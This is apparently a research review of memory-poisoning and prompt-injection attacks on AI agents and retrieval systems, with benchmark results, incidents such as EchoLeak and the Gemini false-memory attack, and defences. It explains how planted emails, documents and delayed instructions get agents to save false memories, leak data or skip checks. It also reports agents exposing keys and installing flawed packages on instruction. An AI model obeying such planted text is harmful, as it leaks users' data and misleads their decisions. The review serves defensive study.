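| Planted text | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: influence | HERMES: saved | HERMES: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Instruction that waits for the user's reply | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
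| Repeated claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a procedure | not applicable | not applicable | 58% | 62% |

On average, OpenClaw saved the planted text in 34.25% of cases and HERMES in 66.67%. The average influence rates were 17.40% and 64.70%.

The influence rates count only cases in which the agent saved something, so they are not end-to-end success rates. Multiplying the save rate by the influence rate for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives end-to-end rates of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. That difference is about eightfold, compared with less than fourfold for influence alone. Some influence rates are also based on very few cases. For example, OpenClaw saved only about 50 of the 600 plausible false facts, and about three of those affected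 the next session.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents write and read memory. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save and compresses conversations sooner. It also puts saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model searches it.

HERMES and OpenClaw saved the instruction triggered by the user's reply about equally often, but it influenced 93% of the later sessions on HERMES and 14% on OpenClaw. This is the best evidence that how an agent reads its memory matters separately from how it writes to it. However, Dash and colleagues did not change one design feature at a time, so other differences between the agents may have contributed.

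The test has other limits besides using a single model. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers put the planted text directly into the prompt and labelled it as untrusted. Putting it there made the attack easier because the agent was certain to see it, but the label may have made the agent more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

### Detectors that read incoming text

Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt injection detectors on the same kinds of attack. They divided the attacks into those with visible signs, mostly explicit instructions, and those that look like an ordinary fact, record or procedure.

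| Detector | Explicit attacks caught | Plausible-looking attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its judge, did best but still missed more than half of the plausible-looking attacks. Its percentages appear to come from a sample of 300 attacks, 120 of them plausible-looking, rather than the whole benchmark. Sampling makes the figures uncertain by several percentage points, which is too little to explain a 42-point gap.

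Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of plausible-looking attacks to 47% but slightly lowered its detection of explicit ones. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a false company policy can read exactly like a true one. This seems right in principle, but PIGuard's improvement suggests that the plausible-looking cases shared some recognisable features, perhaps because one language model wrote them from templates.

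Dong and colleagues found a similar problem with MINJA, their attack on shared memories. One detector was told to look for one patient's data being redirected to another's. It flagged 131 of 135 attack requests on one set of patient records, but none of those on shopping or exam questions. Given a general warning about risk instead, a detector flagged 123 of the 135, but also 34 of 50 harmless requests.

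### MemoryDojo and five memory systems

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, compared memory systems rather than whole agents. Their benchmark has 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. They added a harmful instruction to one tool result, usually in the first task. Every task started with a fresh prompt, so the instruction could reach later tasks only through memory.

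The table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one environment, and the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The first figure in each cell is for plain planted text, and the second is for planted text that another model revised to suit the memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
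| Memora | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |
| Letta | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Graphiti | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |

Mem0 often loses a planted instruction during storage, when it extracts facts from a session, but it retrieves most of what it keeps. Graphiti stores the whole session but often loses the instruction during retrieval, because its search returns short facts about how people and things are related. A-MEM searches notes that can contain much of the original session. Memora can follow a link from a harmless fact to the session it came from, and so retrieve the planted text.

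Agents often retrieved the poisoned text without changing their behaviour. The unrevised text changed behaviour in about a quarter of the tasks where the agent retrieved it, and in 14% with Mem0. On Letta, revising the text raised that rate from 24% to 64% but increased retrieval by only about seven percentage points, so the revision mainly made the agent more likely to act on the text once it was retrieved.

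With Mem0, the revised text triggered the attacker's action immediately in 10% of runs, compared with 21% for the plain text, but it affected more than twice as many later tasks. Testing only the first task would have made the revised text seem less effective than the plain text.

The harm was also concentrated in certain runs. On A-MEM, 21% of later tasks and 46% of runs were affected. If every later task had carried the same independent risk, about three quarters of runs would have been affected. On Letta, the plain text affected 15% of later tasks and 17% of runs, so in the runs it affected, it affected nearly every later task. This is probably because Letta always shows its core memory to the model.

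Yang and colleagues then used the same revised texts with three other models. Graphiti remained the least affected with all of them, while A-MEM and Memora were affected in 24% to 49% of later tasks across the four models. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the planted text every time, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of later tasks. These results don't show which models are safer, because the texts were written to target GPT-5.6-Luna.

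### Copies, unrelated tasks and older memories

An agent that follows a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which creates a second harmful memory. When later tasks retrieved planted text, the results included at least one such copy or rewritten entry 18% to 40% of the time, depending on the memory system, and 37% to 63% of the time with revised text. Deleting the original entry would therefore often leave a copy or rewritten version in memory. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established rule. The matching memories could also be a result of obedience, since an agent that obeys more often will produce more records of obeying.

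In sequences that mixed all four environments, the revised planted text affected 11% to 38% of later tasks in the environment it was written for, but at most 6% of later tasks in the others.

The attack weakened further when Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed sequences after filling the memory with about 48 harmless conversations. The share of later tasks affected fell from 3–14% across systems to 0–5%. Letta, previously the most affected system, became the only one with no later effect. Its retrieval rate dropped from 56% to 8%, perhaps because existing memories changed what it promoted to its core memory. A ranking of memory systems based on nearly empty memories may therefore not hold for an assistant that someone has used for months. Some risk remained, because the 5% of later tasks affected in Memora were spread over 45% of runs.

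Users might not notice the attack from the quality of the agent's work. Agents with poisoned memories still completed 70% to 83% of their tasks, close to the rate without poisoning. Poisoning affected recall more, lowering accuracy on questions about the old conversations for A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, but it made no significant difference for Letta and Memora. These tests used only 31 different questions, so small differences between systems mean little.

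### What the other headline rates count

Other studies report rates that seem to conflict, largely because their attacks start at different points. Dong and colleagues assume the attacker is an ordinary user of a shared memory. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) assumes an agent that runs code it finds in documentation. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only an outside document. Torres and colleagues study an attacker who can only send emails and calendar invitations. *Bad Memory* starts with the harmful text already in the agent's memory files.

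| Study | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 98.2% | Attack requests that produced the intended false reasoning |
| | 76.8% | Later requests about the target that produced it |
| Srivastava and He | 47.9% | Retrieved records that were poisoned |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | 99.8% | Documents that made GPT-5.5 save a false belief or preference |
| | 60–89% | Related agent tasks affected, once the memory was retrieved |
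| Torres and colleagues | about 98% | Planted messages that survived in memory |
| | about 60% | Later requests in which the memory took effect |
| *Bad Memory* | 0–100% | Trials in which the agent followed text already in its files |

### Documents and emails that plant memories

Pulipaka and colleagues call their attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation. Models differed most in how often they saved the false memory. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the memories meant to change an agent's actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. Claude also refused openly more often. The surrounding software affected the results too, since GPT-5.5 saved fewer planted memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

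Once an assistant had saved a memory, it retrieved that memory 90% to 98% of the time when the next request was on a related subject, and 3% to 18% of the time when it was not.

In the paper's results, the 60–89% range measures how often retrieved memories were used, although the introduction presents it as a retrieval rate. Measured end to end, the attack changed 41.0% to 73.9% of related conversations and 3.0% to 66.0% of related agent tasks. The 3.0% almost certainly belongs to Claude, which used a retrieved memory in 60% of related agent tasks but rarely saved one. For unrelated requests, no model exceeded 5%.

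Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on live assistants. The planted memory appeared in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose these attacks from ones that had already worked, so the result shows that the laboratory findings carry over to real products but is weak evidence of how often a new attack would succeed.

Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems with four models, starting from memories of a simulated working week. Every system saved the planted message every time except Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite content before saving it. Mem0 was also the exception in MemoryDojo, where it stored the plain text 61% of the time. Its rate was higher in Torres and colleagues' email study, possibly because that study mainly used false facts and polite requests, which a system built to extract facts is more likely to keep.

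### Shared memories and genuine records

When users share an agent's memory, one user's requests can affect the answers another user gets. With MINJA, for example, an attacker can get a medical agent to save false reasoning that makes it retrieve one patient's data when asked about another. The attack succeeds 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57% on one set of patient records to 99% on web shopping with GPT-4o.

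More harmless requests sometimes weakened the attack. When Dong and colleagues raised the number from 25 to 100, MINJA's success rate on those patient records fell from 69% to 31%, though it stayed above 80% on medication questions and shopping. They suggest that the patient questions were short and similar, so more harmless records competed with the poisoned ones.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much sharper fall in MINJA's success rate. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 7% and 0% when the memory already held six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient.

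The two studies are compatible because Dong and colleagues' harmless requests never mentioned the target, and they sent 15 attack requests while the re-test sent two. A few true records about the same patient seem to protect better than many records about other things, much as true passages did against PoisonedRAG. But the re-test used only one pair of patients, so its exact rates may not generalise.

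Retrieving more records made MINJA more effective. With ten records instead of three, and four attack requests, it succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o mini and 27% with Llama. Retrieving more made PoisonedRAG less effective, because its passages already filled the top places and extra results could only dilute them. In MINJA's case, genuine records held the top places, so a longer list included poisoned records that a shorter one missed.

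The re-test's injection rates were 27% for GPT-4o mini and nearly 100% for Llama with genuine records present, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues attribute the first to what the search returned and the second to what the agent stored.

### Attacks that begin inside the memory

MemoryGraft reports that 47.9% of the records its agent retrieved were poisoned. Twelve test requests retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were poisoned, although only 10 of the 110 records in the store were. Srivastava and He conclude that the agent adopted unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, but they do not report how often this happened. Their attack also depends on the agent running the attacker's code, and an attacker who can achieve that has more direct ways to do damage. In the test, this code built the entire store, including the harmless records.

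*Bad Memory* tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that keep instructions and preferences in text files. The researchers planted three kinds of instruction and ran each test ten times.

| Model | Expose a private key | Install a package with known flaws | Recommend one brand of credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
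| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

With ten trials, a 0% result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in four. GPT-5.2's 0% for the package is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate and copied it into the agent's main instruction file, but left the installation to the user.

The researchers had first tried to get the agents themselves to write untrusted content into these files, and they report that this did not easily succeed. Agents saved planted memories at near-perfect rates elsewhere, but the results may not conflict. These were early attempts without a published success rate, and the files hold the agent's standing instructions. An agent may be less likely to write untrusted content there than to save it with a tool built for storing facts about the user.

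Models sometimes refused an instruction but left it in the file. In a test with two coding sessions separated by an unrelated one, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still in the file at the end of all ten trials. When it spotted the credit card instruction, it usually recommended deletion and left the decision to the user. This is reasonable for an agent that shouldn't rewrite its user's files unasked, but the text remains for the next session, which may run on a weaker model. Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones, apparently because the harmful code from the first session was still in the project and the model treated it as normal practice in the second.

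## Incidents in deployed assistants

Most of the memory attacks described so far ran on test systems. Evidence about assistants in everyday use comes from security companies, vendors and vulnerability databases. Researchers have repeatedly shown that one email or document could make a commercial assistant leak data or save a false memory, and vendors fixed several of these flaws before any known abuse. Businesses and criminals have also started planting text for assistants to read. But none of the cases below has a confirmed victim, and nobody has published how often assistants followed the planted text that investigators found.

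### EchoLeak and the outside email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot searches that email along with the company's own documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that an attacker could use such an email to steal data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is tracked as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked.

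"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot retrieves the email when the user asks a question that matches it.

An email on a single subject would match few questions, so the researchers made theirs relevant to several subjects that employees often ask about. They did this without knowing which embedding model Copilot used. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects but gives no retrieval rate. This fits Chang and colleagues' results with an email agent.

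Four protections then failed.

| Protection | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Keep malicious instructions from reaching the model |
| Link removal | Keep links to outside sites out of Copilot's answers |
| Browser restrictions | Stop the page from loading images from unapproved servers |
| Source references | Show the user which documents Copilot drew on |

Only the classifier could have prevented the model from reading the instructions. Ravia argues that emails carrying such instructions are inherently hard to detect because they can look like ordinary instructions to a colleague. The link removal and browser restrictions were meant to stop data from leaving, but the link removal had gaps and the browser restrictions allowed a Microsoft service that could pass data on. The attack got through every stage: the mailbox accepted the email, the search returned it, the model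 followed its instructions, and the surrounding software sent the data out.

The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the user's name. Cybersecurity Dive describes the exposure more broadly, as potentially everything Copilot can access. The narrower description is more accurate for a single leak, but an attacker could have obtained more data as the user asked Copilot more questions.

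Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Ravia presents it as the first practical attack of its kind, arguing that earlier ones needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious source or could steal only very limited data. Both descriptions seem fair.

### How serious EchoLeak was

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it high, at 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, lists both scores. Both assessments treated the attack as easy, with no account needed by the attacker and no action needed from the victim. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft counted the harm as spreading beyond the flawed component. Microsoft's higher score looks right, since the data could come from mail, files and chats. Neither score measures how likely an attack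 was.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the vulnerability. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia believes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. However, Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the default configuration left most organisations at risk, which implies that another configuration might have helped.

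Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before any known abuse. It said that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none affected. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft also listed the flaw as unexploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure. However, only Microsoft could search the logs of the whole service, and its published statement does not explain how it checked. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, because the email could also make Copilot leave it out of the sources it showed.

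### More Copilot flaws in 2026

Researchers found similar flaws in Microsoft's assistants the following year. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, reported one in June that attackers could exploit with a single click from the victim.

In August, the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that combined malicious links with memory poisoning to make Copilot leak data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers. A link can deliver text straight to an assistant, so CoSnitch probably did not depend on search ranking. The failures occurred after delivery, when Copilot saved malicious content to memory and released data.

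The most important case is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed on 3 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes attacks that began as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that stayed in the inbox until an ordinary request retrieved it. The attacks differed in how they sent the data out. One used code running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic.

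Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells security products and so has an interest in saying this, but the evidence supports it. Almost a year and a half after the EchoLeak fix, an outsider's email could still enter the searchable store, reach the model and direct its behaviour. Microsoft had blocked particular routes for extracting data, and the researchers found others.

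### False memories in Google Gemini

*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published by Embrace The Red in February 2025, describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false personal details in Gemini's long-term memory. He uploaded a document containing hidden instructions and asked Gemini to summarize it. Gemini normally avoids using its memory tool while it handles untrusted content, so the instructions delayed the save until the user's next reply, which Gemini wrongly treated as permission. When Rehberger later asked for the user's age, Gemini gave the false one.

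The user supplied the document, so it did not have to be retrieved by a search. The model followed the planted text, and the check on what could enter memory failed. In later tests by Dash and colleagues, both agents also often saved this kind of delayed instruction.

Google assessed the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual could still be significant. Google has a reasonable case on likelihood, because the attack needs a user to open a stranger's document and continue the conversation, and Gemini shows a notice whenever it saves a memory. The low impact rating is harder to defend, because some users will miss the notice, and although a false age does little harm, a false medical condition or bank contact might do a lot. Rehberger had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before the memory attack.

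Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's assistants, including permanent memory poisoning. These were researchers' demonstrations, with no reported victims.

### Amazon Bedrock and a test chatbot

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a memory attack on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team attacked a travel chatbot it had built itself, so the demonstration was further from a real incident than EchoLeak or the Gemini attack.

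In the demonstration, a user gave the chatbot the address of a malicious web page. Nothing unusual happened in that conversation. When it ended, a model summarised it for the agent's memory and included the page's hidden instructions in the summary. Bedrock adds such summaries to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions. When the user booked a trip days later, the chatbot made the booking correctly but also sent the details to the attacker's server. Again, the attack did not depend on a search retrieving the injected text, because Bedrock loaded it automatically. The agent was also free to contact an outside server.

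Unit 42 stated that this was not a vulnerability in Bedrock and ran the demonstration with the platform's optional guardrails off. Amazon welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate by turning on those guardrails and a check that screens the user's input. Unit 42 repeated Amazon's assessment but gave no results with the protections on, so the demonstration is good evidence only that an unprotected agent can fail in this way. The input check may not help much against this attack, because the user typed only a harmless-looking request to read a page.

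A separate Unit 42 report on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a related service, found that the starter toolkit's default permissions could expose one agent's memory to another. An attacker could exploit this without tricking a model into saving anything.

### Planted text found in the wild

The best evidence of real attempts comes from Microsoft (2026), whose Defender security team examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. The team found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in industries including health, finance and legal services. The links, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, opened an assistant with a prompt filled in. Besides asking for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools for making such buttons were already available.

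These links bypass the retrieval barrier because a click gives the assistant the text as if the user had written it. An assistant that treats outside documents as untrusted may therefore still follow the text. Microsoft counted attempts to write to memory but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the text or how many recommendations changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract based on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

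Microsoft suggests that the technique is already widespread. Fifty prompts are weak evidence for that, although a survey of email links would miss most buttons on websites, so the true number may be higher.

In August 2026, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. In October, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign aimed at both people and their assistants. Mascellino (2026) explains in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the message carried a malicious attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. An assistant that followed the hidden instructions could present the email as genuine or urgent.

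The clear failure was at admission, where coming from a public-sector domain helped the sample past filters that judge the sender's reputation. Retrieval would not have protected someone whose assistant summarises every message. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the published account reports no case of an assistant following the instructions.

### What incident reports cannot show about frequency

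Estimating how often these attacks work requires knowing how many times assistants read planted text and how many times they acted on it. The companies that run the assistants are best placed to count both, but none has published these figures for the cases above.

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor substitute because it depends on how hard people look. Gruss told Goldman that Aim's team spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. The reports don't show whether Copilot appears in them so often because it is weaker than its rivals or because more researchers study it.

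In November 2026, GCVE still listed an automated estimate of a 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days. Microsoft had fixed the flaw 17 months earlier on the only servers that run Copilot, so it is unclear what the estimate means for customers.

News coverage and incident databases also present some demonstrations as attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, covered ReLeak, which was researchers' work, under a headline that called it a "campaign". The OECD's incident monitor, which publishes AI-written summaries of news stories, listed Rehberger's demonstration as *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). Its entry on the Defender findings, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), gives the number of companies as over 50, apparently a confusion of the 50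 prompts with the 31 companies behind them. Anyone who counts such entries as attacks will include demonstrations and miss every attack that nobody noticed.

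## Defences at each stage and how well they hold

Microsoft fixed several of the Copilot flaws by closing routes through which data could leave. Other defences act earlier by controlling who can write to the store, changing how the search ranks documents, checking the retrieved passages, or limiting what the agent can do after reading them.

Many of these defences work well against the attacks their designers tested but less well against an attacker who adapts to them. A fluent false statement is the hardest case for nearly all of them because it is relevant to the question, it contains no instruction to detect, and sometimes nothing else in the store contradicts it.

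### Controlling who writes to the store

If outsiders cannot add documents to the store, the search cannot return documents they planted. In the office example, the planted note on the Maple Room would not have reached the store if only the facilities team could add notes about rooms. Write permissions work equally well against instructions and false facts, because they restrict who can add a document, whatever it contains.

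Many stores have to accept outside content, however. A mailbox must accept email from strangers, and a web search covers pages that anyone can write. For these stores, a system can record each item's provenance (where it came from and who supplied it). It can then exclude outside sources from sensitive searches, or refuse to make a payment based only on an outsider's email.

The provenance record has to come from the system that received the item, since an attacker can make a document name any source.

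An agent can also easily lose provenance when it rewrites a stranger's email as a note in its long-term memory. Permissions don't always stop false or malicious content that arrives through authorized users. The attacker in MINJA was an ordinary user of a shared memory, and an employee with permission to edit a company wiki may copy a false claim into it in good faith.

The case for permissions and provenance is strong, but it rests mostly on general security practice because few researchers have measured how much they help.

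### RAGPart and RAGMask

A planted document often ranks high because of a short piece of text that the attacker added for the search. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two defences that try to cancel the effect of that text.

RAGPart cuts each document into fragments and embeds the fragments separately. It averages the embeddings of several fragments at a time, runs a search for every possible combination, and passes on the documents that turn up most often. Genuine documents still turn up because a fragment usually means roughly the same as the whole. The attacker's added text affects only some fragments, and averaging dilutes it.

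Suppose a planted document has five fragments, two of which contain the added text, and RAGPart averages three at a time. Of the ten possible combinations, one contains neither affected fragment, six contain one and three contain both. If one affected fragment is too diluted to get the document retrieved, at most three of the ten searches retrieve it. If one is enough, nine do. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume the first case in their mathematical analysis, so the evidence that dilution happens has to come from the experiments.

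RAGMask works on the search results. It takes more candidate documents than the model needs, hides one short stretch of each document at a time, and recalculates the document's similarity score against the question. If hiding a stretch makes the score drop sharply, say from 0.84 to 0.50, RAGMask deletes that stretch. It then ranks the shortened documents again and keeps the best. A genuine document's score should drop less, because its relevance doesn't depend on a few words.

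Pathmanathan and colleagues tested RAGPart and RAGMask on two document collections with four embedding models and four kinds of attack. Both defences reduced how often the search returned a planted document under every kind of attack. RAGPart reduced it slightly more, but RAGMask lost fewer genuine documents. Perplexity filtering and rephrasing again failed against attacks written in readable prose.

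RAGPart does most of its work in advance but needs a larger index, with ten entries per document in the example above. RAGMask runs the embedding model many times for each request. Neither needs extra calls to the main language model, which would usually take more compute.

The planted documents in these tests were unrelated to the question until the attacker added text to them, and both defences work best in that situation. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can stop a false document that matches the question without added text, such as one that says the capital of France is Berlin when the question is about the capital of France. They argue that no defence at the search stage could, because an embedding model measures what a text is about, not whether it is true. This is convincing for any defence that uses only the text and its similarity to the question, though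 information about a document's source could still help.

They also argue that an attacker would find RAGPart hard to evade. They built a new attack to test their defences but trained it to get past the search, not the defences themselves, so the argument still needs an adaptive test.

### RobustRAG's separate answers and vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that assumes some planted passages will reach the model. RobustRAG has the model answer the question separately for each passage or small group of passages, then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer from its own group but not the answers from other groups.

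Suppose the search for the meeting room with a piano returns five notes. The answer is the Oak Room in every genuine note and the Maple Room in every planted one.

| Planted notes among the five | Votes for the Oak Room | Votes for the Maple Room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

The attacker needs three planted notes to win this vote. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, where the model read all five passages together, two planted passages were enough for most questions. But the example assumes that every genuine note answers the question. If only two genuine notes mention the piano and the model replies "I don't know" to the rest, two planted notes are enough for a tie.

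Voting makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. Suppose the attacker can plant at most *m* passages, and the genuine passages that remain give $v_1$ votes to the leading answer and $v_2$ to the runner-up. The leading answer must win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

because *m* planted passages can add at most *m* votes to the runner-up, whatever they say. This covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

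Answers to open-ended questions are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "the Oak Room" and "it's in the Oak Room". One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the separate answers and has the model write a reply from the common ones. Another version combines the probabilities for each next word.

The table shows results for two 7-billion-parameter models with one planted passage among ten. "Guaranteed" is the share of questions that the system is certain to answer correctly, no matter what the attacker writes in the passage.

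| Questions | Correct with no attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Current events, short answer | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Natural Questions, short answer | 53–62% | 26–36% |

RobustRAG did better against real attacks than its guaranteed minimum. PoisonedRAG and injected instructions succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. On question answering, RobustRAG lowered accuracy without an attack by no more than about 7 percentage points. Responses took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. The increase is less than tenfold even with ten separate answers, because the model reads only one passage for each.

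The guarantee weakens as the number of planted passages rises, and it disappears when they make up five of the ten. A vote cannot help if every retrieved record is poisoned, as Chen and colleagues noted about AgentPoison and as the bottom row of the piano example shows. To poison every retrieved record, the attacker must plant at least as many matching records as the agent retrieves.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested an adapted version of RobustRAG's keyword method against PoisonedRAG, with five retrieved passages per question. A language model judged whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. With one planted passage per question, 38% of the answers that received a clear judgement endorsed the claim on HotpotQA, and 23% did on Natural Questions. With five planted passages, the figures rose to 71% and 57%.

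Many HotpotQA questions require facts from two documents, which exposes another weakness. A model that sees only one of them may have to answer "I don't know", while a planted passage contains a complete answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that a single passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder questions into parts. A simple vote would probably fail on the tasks in *DRNOISE*, in which no single record states the correct answer.

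### RevPRAG and TRACE

Two detectors look for signs of poisoning in how the model processes the retrieved text. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The method records activations when the model answers correctly from genuine passages and when it gives the attacker's answer after reading planted ones. It trains a small network to tell the two apart, then gives each new answer the label of the most similar recorded example.

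*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved documents influences the model as it begins to answer. If the same influential words recur in several documents, TRACE runs a second check and then raises an alarm. This suits PoisonedRAG, whose five passages all support the same false answer. TRACE also identified at least part of that answer in 81% of attacks, which could help an operator find the planted passages.

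| | RevPRAG | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 97.0–99.9% | 88.1% |
| False alarms | 0.1–7.0% | 13.2% |
| Time per question | about 0.002 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Access required | The model's activations | The model's weights |

The TRACE figures are averages for its balanced setting with five retrieved documents. Companies that use a commercial model through its provider can't run either detector themselves, though the provider could.

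RevPRAG looks far better, but its test was easier in that Tan and colleagues compared successful attacks with correct answers and left out the model's ordinary mistakes. The results therefore don't show how often RevPRAG would mistake an ordinary error for an attack. Tan and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as close to 1%, although it reached 7.0% for Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA. RevPRAG also learns from examples of known attacks, and they suggest retraining it when new ones appear. They did not report a test against an attacker who tries to make the activations look normal.

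The detectors differ most when few of the retrieved passages are false. RevPRAG caught at least 97% of successful attacks even with only one planted passage. TRACE's detection rate fell to 23% when three of the five documents were poisoned and to 10% when only one was. With a more sensitive setting, TRACE raised an alarm for 68% of the single-document attacks but identified part of the false answer in only 8%, so many of those alarms may have been unrelated to the planted document.

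Detectors based on search scores have the opposite weakness: they can miss attacks that plant several similar passages. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for an unusual spread or gap in the scores of the retrieved passages, each set to flag 1% of clean searches. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when there was one planted passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five. The detectors can spot one planted passage because its score may differ from those of the four genuine passages retrieved with it, but when all five are planted and similar, there are no genuine scores for comparison.

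TRACE also has trouble with longer lists of documents.

| Documents retrieved | Attacks detected | False alarms | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% | 3.8 seconds |
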